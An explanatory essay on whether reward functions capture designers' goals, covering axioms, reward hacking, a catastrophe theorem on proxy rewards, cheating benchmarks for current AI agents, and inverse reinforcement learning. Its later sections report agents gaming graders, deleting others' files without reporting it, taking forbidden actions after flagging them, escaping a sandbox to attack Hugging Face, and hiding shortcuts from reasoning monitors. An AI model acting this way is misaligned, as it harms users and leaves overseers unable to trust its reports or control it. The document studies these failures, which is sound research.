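Bowling and colleagues consider a person who compares histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and lotteries between histories. They prove that a Markov reward can express the person's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

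| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, the person prefers one or finds them equally good | Being unable to rank justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C | Preferring apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not change their order | Wanting as much fruit as possible within a limit on average risk |
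| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any added risk of catastrophe, however small |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before A and B multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | Wanting the cart to keep to the same side |

If all five hold, every history h has a utility u(h), the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, and for any event t that comes before h,

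u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

Here r(t) is the reward for the event and γ(t) is a discount that can vary between events. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, a γ of 1 gives undiscounted sums, and a γ of 0 marks the end of a task.

The first four axioms are already enough for a reward of a kind, since the designer can pay the agent the change in utility that each event brings. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom makes it possible to forget the past. It follows from the equation that

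u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)],

so a shared beginning can shrink the difference between two futures but never reverse it. The cart owner's preference does reverse. After the cart has kept left in corridor A, keeping left in B is better, and after it has kept right, keeping right is better.

Rejecting only the fifth axiom does little to weaken Sutton's hypothesis, because the designer can add memory to the state, but the other axioms are harder to do without.

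### Absolute safety

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study a designer who treats one outcome as infinitely bad. For this designer, no amount of fruit would justify even a tiny increase in the chance of a catastrophe. This preference breaks Continuity. The designer prefers a large harvest to a small one, but prefers the small harvest to a lottery between the large harvest and a catastrophe if the catastrophe has any chance of happening. No such lottery is therefore exactly as good as the small harvest.

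A large penalty does not fully capture this preference. If the penalty for a catastrophe equals the reward for a million kilograms of fruit, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe lowers the expected reward by only one gram's worth, and the robot will accept that chance for a single cherry. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the designer needs two numbers, compared in order. The agent first maximises the probability of safety and uses the expected reward only to break ties. Vamplew and colleagues also say that one number cannot represent strict priorities of this kind.

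This is an exception to the reward hypothesis, but few people would want such a preference. If staying in the shed were safer by one part in a billion, the robot would never pick any fruit. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals that allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice, and that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

### Limits on risk

Suppose the owner wants as much fruit as possible while keeping the average daily chance of damage to 5% or less. A steep orchard yields 100 kg a day with a 10% chance of damage, and a flat one yields 50 kg with no risk, so the owner chooses the flat orchard. Then suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot works. The steep orchard now averages 50 kg a day at 5% risk and the flat one 25 kg at no risk, so the owner switches to the steep orchard. Adding the same coin toss to both options has reversed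 the owner's preference, which violates Independence.

Without that coin toss, the best plan would be to choose between the orchards at random each day, for an average of 75 kg at 5% risk. No reward function can make this plan better than both of the plans that stick to one orchard, because its expected reward is always halfway between theirs.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that animals' goals have this form. An animal has to keep its temperature and its chance of being eaten within survivable limits, which they see as constraints to satisfy rather than quantities to maximise. But the limit on temperature applies to the animal's actual temperature, and a reward that falls steeply near the limit can represent it. Only a limit on average risk produces the reversal in the orchard example, and it is less clear that animals have such a limit.

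Other goals concern the spread of outcomes. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it chooses the opposite of what it received, so its total is always 1. It has to remember the first number to do this, so here too the designer can fix the problem by adding that number to the state.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues develop this idea in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) by adding a "stock" to the state, a running total of past rewards adjusted for discounting. An agent can then aim for a particular total, and a single agent trained on the video game Pong could reach various final scores on request. They also show that classic methods of maximising expected reward cannot optimise some objectives, even with a stock. *Recursive Reward Aggregation*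 (2025) keeps the rewards unchanged but has the agent combine them over time using rules other than a sum. The rule has to work with a fixed amount of memory as the rewards arrive, which excludes the median.

Some objectives that expected reward cannot express are not worth having. One example is maximising the average harvest minus its variance. This objective correctly ranks a certain 4 kg above a certain 1 kg. But a 50% chance of 4 kg scores 2 − 4 = −2, and a 50% chance of 1 kg scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so it ranks the chance of the smaller harvest higher.

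### Outcomes that nobody can rank

Completeness is probably the axiom critics have most reason to reject. Hamidi and Deacon reject it for evolution as a whole. Grass and grasshoppers both persist in their own ways, and neither is better than the other, so no reward could represent what evolution is "for". This seems right, but it leaves open whether a reward could express one grasshopper's goals. Hamidi and Deacon say they are not contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms.

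Human designers have no opinion about most pairs of outcomes, and for some pairs, such as a little more justice versus a little more mercy, they may never form one. A reward function can match every comparison they do make, but it also ranks the outcomes in all the other pairs, and the agent will act on those rankings too, although nobody chose them.

### Existing is not the same as being known

Bowling and colleagues describe an algorithm that turns preferences satisfying the five axioms into a reward function. It considers every possible event happening once and happening twice in a row, and ranks all of these outcomes from worst to best. It then finds each outcome's utility by searching for a lottery between the best and worst outcomes that the person finds equally good. The reward for an event is its utility when it happens once, and the discount depends on how much utility a repetition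 adds.

The number of steps grows only slightly faster than the number of events, but there can be a huge number of events. If a robot observes 30 yes-or-no facts and has two actions, there are more than two billion. Someone would have to answer several questions about each event, such as whether they would prefer it for certain or a gamble with a 37% chance of the best outcome and a 63% chance of the worst.

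Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. The designer may therefore also need to know which environment the agent will work in.

Vamplew and colleagues make a related point about Silver and colleagues' example of a squirrel whose reward might be survival. Even if a squirrel behaves as though it were maximising that reward, knowing this doesn't help anyone write a reward that would make a robot behave like a squirrel.

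Designers could use a more expressive language for goals, such as formulas about the order of events or short programs that compute rewards. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) list several such languages and rate most of them as more expressive than Markov reward. They attribute much of the popularity of Markov rewards to how easily algorithms can compute with them. But designers with a more expressive language would still have to work out what they want. The eight driving teams in Knox and colleagues' study adjusted their weights by hand, even though a reward function that expressed exactly what they wanted may have existed.

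## What happens when the written reward is slightly wrong?

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress. OpenAI used the score as the reward, expecting a high-scoring agent to finish the race as well. The agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there to hit them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more on average than human players.

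The score was the proxy reward, the function OpenAI used in training. The true reward would have expressed what OpenAI wanted, a boat that raced well. Researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming when an agent scores highly on a proxy in a way its designer did not intend. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues object to both terms because they imply the agent is at fault, when it has correctly optimised a flawed function.

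The score is a fair guide to how well human players race, because people who start a race usually try to finish it. OpenAI's agent did not have this tendency. It tried things that few human players would bother with, and some of them earned high scores without good racing.

### The same error under a harder search

Suppose the owner of the fruit-picking robot rewards it for the weight on the scales at the end of the day. Almost all of its possible policies bring in between 0 and 100 kg of fruit, with every amount equally likely. But one policy in 10,000 puts 200 kg of stones on the scales and brings in no fruit. The robot tries some policies at random and keeps the one with the heaviest reading.

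| Policies tried | Average reading on the scales | Average fruit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 kg | 50 kg |
| 10 | 91 kg | 91 kg |
| 100 | 100 kg | 98 kg |
| 1,000 | 109 kg | 90 kg |
| 10,000 | 163 kg | 37 kg |
| 100,000 | 200 kg | about 5 grams |

Every row uses the same reward function, which is exactly right for 99.99% of policies. The chance of finding the stones rises from almost zero in a short search to almost one in a long search. An owner who watched only the scales would see steady improvement down the table.

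A proxy can score a policy too low or too high. When it scores one too low, the learner passes that policy over, but another is usually nearly as good. The learner is more likely to keep a policy that the proxy scores too high, so a harder search turns up more of the errors that make bad policies look good. This is one form of Goodhart's law, which people usually state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

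### The price of a crash

Knox and colleagues looked for errors in published rewards without training anything. They reviewed 19 papers on autonomous driving and studied ten closely, nine of which gave enough detail to calculate the return from a whole drive.

They first compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return to the one that crashed.

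Their second test measures how much risk is acceptable under a reward function. Suppose a reward function gives 10 per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and subtracts 150 for a crash. Arriving is worth 100, staying parked is worth 0, and crashing halfway is worth 50 − 150 = −100. A car that arrives half the time and crashes halfway the other half averages 0, the same as staying parked. For every crash, it drives 15 km on average, one full trip plus one half trip. So under this reward function, a car that averages more than 15 km between crashes does better by driving than by staying parked.

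Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for each of the nine published rewards and compared it with the records of human drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still break even. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the crash risk of their age group by 37, but a 2,000-fold gap leaves a lot of room for error. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

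The obvious correction is a bigger penalty. In the example, the penalty would have to be 10 million to move the break-even point to one crash per million kilometres. But a beginner that crashes constantly would then learn to stay parked, since that would maximise its reward. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, since a penalty that suits a bad driver is much too low for a good one.

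None of these cars seems to have learned a fault as obvious as circling in a lagoon. Knox and colleagues suspect that the designers had already noticed such behaviour and adjusted their rewards to stop it. Subtler faults remained. For example, one team reported that its car stayed in the middle of the track, where its reward was highest, instead of taking the best line through the bends. At least 13 of the 19 papers used rewards as hints about how to drive, such as steering straight or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

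### How much a designer would have to specify

Most known examples of reward hacking did little harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask whether that would still be true of a far more capable agent. They consider errors of any kind, whereas their earlier paper was about proxies that confuse means with ends.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, an outcome is a whole future, such as everything a coding agent will observe while it is in use. The true reward r* gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer cannot write r* down exactly, so supplies a proxy r̂ before the agent has learned anything about its environment. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about, and the researchers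 call such objectives "consequentialist". The model does not cover training an agent to imitate people's actions, because the training objective then depends on the actions themselves.

The mutual information I(r*; r̂) measures how much information the proxy reward r̂ carries about the true reward r*. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a designer conveys what they want in a message of k bits, the resulting proxy can carry at most k bits of information about r*.

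Two baselines define what counts as a catastrophe.

The first, which Marklund and colleagues call the contemporary value, V₀, is the best average result from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but leaves the world about as good as it was.

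The second, which they call the primordial value, V̄, is the best average result when a fully informed agent maximises a reward that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. The robot is now superintelligent, and its reward is a random network that assigns scores to camera images. It would do everything in its power to produce the highest-scoring images, which might show a world nothing like the present one. They expect V̄ to be close to zero and far below V₀.

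A result is catastrophic if its true value is below a threshold V†, which can be anywhere from slightly above V̄ up to V₀. At the top of that range, a result counts as catastrophic even if it is only slightly worse than never having deployed the agent.

The theorem states that an agent can reach the threshold only if

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ b), where b = V̄ + σ̄/2.

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the unrelated reward. To find p, take each outcome and ask how likely a capable agent would be to bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The highest of these probabilities is p. The function D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

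D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

A simple case in the paper shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer must write the proxy without knowing which group that will be, and the agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in it. For the agent to reach a safe outcome half the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in about half the groups. D(0.5 ‖ 0.001) is about 4 bits, so a million groups require at least 4 million bits.

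With a billion groups, the minimum would be 4 billion bits. A person who chooses the better of two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion such choices. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, and conclude that almost any fixed consequentialist objective leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough.

In one hypothetical example from the literature, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward is based on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most power cuts happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit and the system shuts itself down, so the agent loosens the limits. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The risk of a huge blackout rises while both measures look excellent. An agent that made random changes would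 be much less dangerous, because it would struggle to get any of them accepted.

### Why less optimisation can be better

In the table for the fruit robot, the harvest was largest after about 100 tries. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' law. Instead of letting the agent choose the policy with the highest proxy reward, they have it choose a probability distribution P over policies that maximises

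λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀).

P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies, and the KL term penalises P more the further it moves from P₀. λ sets how hard the agent optimises. The solution is P₀ with each policy's probability multiplied by e^(λ × its proxy reward), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

For the fruit robot, let P₀ be a random choice among all its policies, and measure the proxy reward in hundreds of kilograms. At λ = 0 the robot chooses at random and brings in 50 kg on average. At λ = 5 it brings in 75 kg, because it favours good harvests but chooses the stones only 7% of the time. At λ = 10 it chooses the stones 96% of the time and brings in about 4 kg.

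According to the theorem, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero give a better result than V₀, as long as some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The proof doesn't give a way to find the right λ, and the improvement might be tiny. The fruit robot's owner could not find the right λ by watching the scales, because the reading keeps rising after the harvest has started to fall, so someone would have to weigh the fruit separately.

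Developers already limit optimisation in both of these ways, by stopping training early or by adding a penalty that keeps a language model close to an earlier version of itself. OpenAI used such a penalty in the experiment where the reward's sign was flipped. Both methods also limit how useful the system can become. A consequentialist objective is attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but an agent that stays close to familiar behaviour may never discover a cure.

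### Testing the assumptions

The theorem depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how hard any particular outcome is to bring about, and nobody has measured either. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about 10 bits will identify one, however long its description. With V† at 0.5, D would reach a terabyte only if b had almost five trillion zeros after the decimal point. That is conceivable, since most possible streams of data are noise that nobody would value, but it is an assumption about the world and doesn't follow from the theorem.

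The theorem also assumes that the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. So a designer who objects to a blackout on Monday has given the agent no information about a blackout on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this problem and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known classes and every outcome in a class has the same reward. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching a class. They argue that grouping outcomes this way barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. In the extreme case, where either every outcome in a class is attainable or none is, p does not change.

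That extreme case seems unrealistic for broad classes of futures, such as all those in which the grid runs roughly as it does now. An agent could hardly ever bring about one exact future from this class, down to the last sensor reading, but in almost any environment it could bring about some future in the class by leaving the software alone. For this class p is therefore close to 1, and the enormous multiplier disappears. A reward that favoured this class above all others would need few bits to be safe, but it would also give the agent nothing useful to do. The hard part would be describing the class so that it excludes a grid with faked sensor readings.

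Another assumption is that the designer's wishes are independent of what the environment makes attainable, but people's wishes are related to what they can get. Evolution gave animals a liking for things their surroundings could provide, and people mostly want things that exist, such as food, company and working electricity. This connection might reduce how much a designer needs to specify, though nobody has worked out by how much.

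Finally, the agent in the theorem knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy perfectly. Today's models learn during training and then run with frozen parameters. Marklund and colleagues do not settle when such a model is safe. It may pursue a goal other than maximising its training reward, a problem called goal misgeneralisation.

The theorem shows that if human values generalise poorly across outcomes and an agent can reach strange outcomes that nobody considered, a proxy written in advance is very unlikely to be safe. It does not establish how close any existing system is to that situation.

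### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

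| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

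The small differences near the top mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between 1% and 60% is far too big to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

These tests measure what agents do after training, so they cannot show which reward, if any, led a model to cheat. An agent that deletes the wrong file may have been careless. But *Why do models task game* reports evidence that some cheating is more calculated. Whether the model DeepSeek v4 Pro cheats depends on what it believes about oversight, how capable the grader is, and whether partial success earns points, a pattern that carelessness would not explain.

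Many models cheat, both in programming and in other tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, five without coding, in which a model could score highly through unintended actions. Every model they tested exploited this at non-negligible rates in most of the settings. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own evaluations in July 2026, counting any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. It used an automated monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions in hacking exercises and then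 took those actions.

Agents also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, who could see their teammates' submissions. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work, compared with 94% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new task on which no teammate had yet submitted anything, where 70% of agents cheated if their earlier record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had been empty.

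### A penalty in the wrong place

A developer might add a penalty to stop cheating, but the penalty is part of the written reward and can also be slightly wrong. For example, a training run might mistakenly apply the penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem.

The model can avoid this penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. If shortcuts still raise its score, taking them without mentioning them yields a higher reward. The developer would see the model mention fewer shortcuts and might interpret this as progress, even if the model was taking as many as before.

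Such an error could do more damage than the one in the boat race. Anyone watching the boat could see that something was wrong, but the misplaced penalty would hide the problem from people, and from monitors like AISI's that read a model's reasoning.

### Can designers keep patching?

One can reasonably argue that small errors in the reward are not a great worry. Marklund and colleagues accept that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix the reward. For example, OpenAI could have rewarded its boat for finishing the race. The driving teams seem to have removed their worst loopholes just by watching their cars.

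Reports from users also suggest that most misbehaviour does little harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm. It labelled only 6% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints. People probably report dramatic failures more often than dull ones, so the true share of severe cases could be lower, but the complaints also leave out any cheating that users didn't notice.

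Newer models also seem to cheat less, even though they are more capable. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. This suggests that capability alone doesn't determine how much models cheat.

The total harm also depends on how much damage each cheat does. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and more damaging. A fall from 14.1% to 4.1% leaves the total harm unchanged if the average cheat becomes 3.4 times as harmful. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal recounts that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.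 The agents did roughly what the boat did, but they were far more capable and had access to other people's computers.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that harmless cheating is a warning about how a model will behave when more is at stake. That could be true, but measuring how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks cannot establish it.

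Patches also tend to cover only the faults that have already appeared. Knox and colleagues point out that a designer who tunes a reward by trial and error tests it with one learner and a limited amount of training. The designer then usually trains for longer on the final version, which searches more policies under the same reward. If the fruit robot's owner finds and removes nine out of ten of the policies that use stones, one in 100,000 remains. A search of 10,000 policies now ends in one that uses stones about 10% of the time, compared with 63% before, but a search of 100,000 policies does so 63% of the time again. To keep the risk from rising, the owner has to remove nine tenths of the remaining faults each time the robot's search grows tenfold, and those faults are the hardest to find.

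In 2017, William Saunders and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Road Runner, and it learned to get itself killed near the end of the first level so that it could replay the level for more points. They trained a second network on human judgements to block such moves, but the blocker did not work properly in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent learned to get itself killed there. To study faults that designers have not foreseen, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable loopholes in computing tasks and tests whether warnings to the model prevent exploits they don't describe.

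The catastrophe theorem assumes that the proxy never changes after the agent starts learning, so it does not prove that patching must eventually fail. Marklund and colleagues argue separately that a designer can rule out any particular failure once someone has identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Patching can therefore work only if failures show up while they are still small enough to survive, as they did with the boat and the driving teams. An agent that loosened a power grid's safety limits and edited the simulator would give its designer no such warning, and a model that had learned not to mention its shortcuts would give less warning than before. Falling cheating rates suggest that the failures testers know how to look for are becoming rarer, but they are weak evidence about other failures.

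Marklund and colleagues suggest continually updating the proxy while the agent works. The designer could correct the agent as it acts, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from its surroundings what people want. Such an agent would have to treat its written reward as evidence of the designer's wishes, and it would need a way to infer those wishes from what people say and do.

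## Can a reward be recovered from behaviour?

An agent that treats its written reward as evidence of what people want needs more evidence, and it could get some by watching what people do. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recounts, Christiano and colleagues noted in 2017 that reinforcement learning does not specify which reward would "train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg". But most people can scramble an egg, so a robot could watch someone do it and work out what they were trying to achieve.

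Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour when the observer knows everything else about the agent's situation. Kalman asked a similar question about control systems in 1964. Russell pointed out in 1998 that the problem has no unique answer, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

The least useful answer is a reward of zero, which fits any behaviour, including the fruit-picking robot's. Ng and Russell avoided this in 2000 by choosing, from the rewards that fit, the one under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes zero, but choosing the widest margin is a convention, not evidence about the true reward. Suppose the robot's rewards for staying have to lie between −2 and 2. The widest margin then comes from a reward of −2 in the near field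 and 2 in the far one, even though the robot actually earns 1 for each step in the near field.

Copying the agent's policy would avoid the ambiguity, but a reward is more useful when the surroundings change. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change how they decide when a government changes its policies, so their past behaviour is a poor guide to the effect of a new policy. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied too little to predict the effect of a cut from past data. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off and bring in more revenue.

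### Learning from inconsistent choices

An agent that always takes its best action shows which action is best, but not by how much. Real behaviour is less consistent, and the maximum-entropy model makes use of this. It assumes that the agent values unpredictability as well as reward. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is zero if the agent always does the same thing, and highest if it takes all actions equally often. The agent maximises the expected value of

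Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + λ × (entropy of its choice in state sₜ)],

where λ sets the weight on unpredictability. The best policy then takes each action with probability

π(a|s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ].

As in Q-learning, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. V(s) is the value of state s and also makes the action probabilities add up to 1.

The more one action's value exceeds another's, the more likely the agent is to choose it over the other. With λ = 1, the agent takes an action four times as often as another if its value is 1.39 higher. With λ = 0.1, the same difference makes the better action about a million times as likely.

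A reward of zero no longer explains every behaviour, because an agent with that reward would take all actions equally often. But the observer still can't tell how large the rewards are, since doubling both the rewards and λ doesn't change behaviour. Researchers usually set λ to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units.

### All the rewards that fit

Suppose the observer has watched for long enough to know every probability π(a|s) exactly. With λ = 1, the formula for the policy gives

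log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Substituting this and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows everything on the right except V, and Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour does not restrict V at all. For any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward under which an agent behaves exactly as observed and has v as its value function. Only rewards obtained this way are consistent with the behaviour.

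With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state. The terms containing v have the same form as the potential-based shaping rewards that leave optimal policies unchanged.

For example, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 lives in two rooms, A and B, and can stay or switch at each step. It switches 80% of the time in A and stays 80% of the time in B. Setting v to 0 in both rooms gives a mild reward, the logarithm of each action's probability. Keeping v(A) at 0 and setting v(B) to 10 gives an extreme reward.

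| Room | Action | Probability | Mild reward | Extreme reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| A | Switch | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.22 − 9 = −9.22 |
| B | Stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.22 + 10 − 9 = 0.78 |
| B | Switch | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 + 10 = 8.39 |

Under the extreme reward, an agent that leaves B earns 8.39 but gives up the higher future value of being in B, and coming back brings a reward of −9.22. Staying in B is worth 0.78 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.78, while leaving is worth 8.39 + 0.9 × 0 = 8.39. The difference is 1.39, the same as under the mild reward, so under both rewards the agent stays four times as often as it leaves.

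Suppose the door out of B jams, so an agent that tries to switch remains in B. Both actions now lead to B, so only their immediate rewards matter. With the mild reward, the agent still chooses to stay 80% of the time. With the extreme reward, it receives 8.39 whenever it tries the door and never incurs the penalty for returning, so it tries the door 99.95% of the time. An observer who had watched the agent only while the door worked could not have predicted which of these would happen, however long they watched.

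The prediction also depends on whether the agent is rewarded for trying to leave B or for leaving it. Suppose the terms containing v depend on where the agent actually ends up, as a shaping reward does. Trying the jammed door then earns −1.61 + 10 − 9 = −0.61 under the extreme reward, and the agent chooses to stay 80% of the time under both rewards. While the door works, every attempt to leave succeeds, so behaviour can't show whether the agent is rewarded for the attempt or for leaving.

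Many maximum-entropy methods in effect select the mild reward. As Cao and colleagues point out, these methods treat an action's probability as depending only on its immediate reward, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator ignores the future.

### Watching under different conditions

An observer can separate the agent's immediate rewards from its concern for the future by watching the same reward at work under different conditions.

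Suppose a more impatient agent has the same reward but a discount factor of 0, so it considers only the present step. With the mild reward, it would behave exactly like the patient agent. With the extreme reward, it would stay in A and switch out of B, each 99.95% of the time. More generally, the logarithm of its odds of staying in A is

−1.39 + 0.9 × [v(B) − v(A)],

so watching it reveals the difference between v(B) and v(A). The observer then knows the reward except for a constant added to every entry, which makes no difference to behaviour in a task that never ends.

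An experimenter could also learn about the reward by jamming the door, because both actions in B would then lead to the same place and the agent's choices there would depend only on their immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent under two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, is enough to find the reward up to a constant if the two differ in the right way.

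*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a test that a computer can run. If only the discount factor differs, the test subtracts the transition matrix of each action from that of a reference action and stacks the results. The stacked matrix must have a rank one less than the number of states. For the two rooms, subtracting "switch" from "stay" gives a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which has rank 1, so the rooms pass. An observer who has only estimated the transition probabilities needs a different test, because small errors can change the rank.

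Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of agents is enough to identify the reward if part of the state changes regardless of what the agents do. The fruit robot might get an extra reward on sunny days, for example, but its behaviour wouldn't reveal this because it can't influence the weather. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the weather stays outside the robot's control.

A single agent can be enough to identify the reward if it has a deadline. It has no future to consider on its last step, so it chooses like the impatient agent. One step earlier, it looks exactly one step ahead. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kim and colleagues prove necessary and sufficient conditions for finding the reward in deterministic environments and give algorithms to test for them. Cao and colleagues extend this analysis to stochastic environments and explain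 that it assumes the reward function stays the same at every step.

In one simple case, the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps. Watching many runs of d + 1 steps is then enough, so runs of two steps are enough for the two rooms. The cart that alternates between two corridors fails the conditions because it can be in only one of them at any given time. Adding c to every reward in corridor A and subtracting c/γ from every reward in corridor B would not change what it does.

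### Assuming that actions don't matter

An observer who has only one agent to watch, and no deadline, can instead make an assumption about the reward, commonly that it depends on the state and not on the action. In the two rooms, staying in A and switching out of A must then earn the same reward, which requires v(B) to be 1.54 higher than v(A). The reward is −1.61 in A and −0.07 in B, up to a constant, so a step in B earns 1.54 more than a step in A.

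Behaviour can sometimes refute this assumption. If the agent stayed in B only 70% of the time but still switched out of A 80% of the time, no reward of this kind would fit. When a reward does fit, it is unique up to a constant only if the agent's choices connect the states well enough. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if there is some state from which the agent can choose to move to either. In a deterministic environment, connecting the states well enough means that chains of these links connect all of them.

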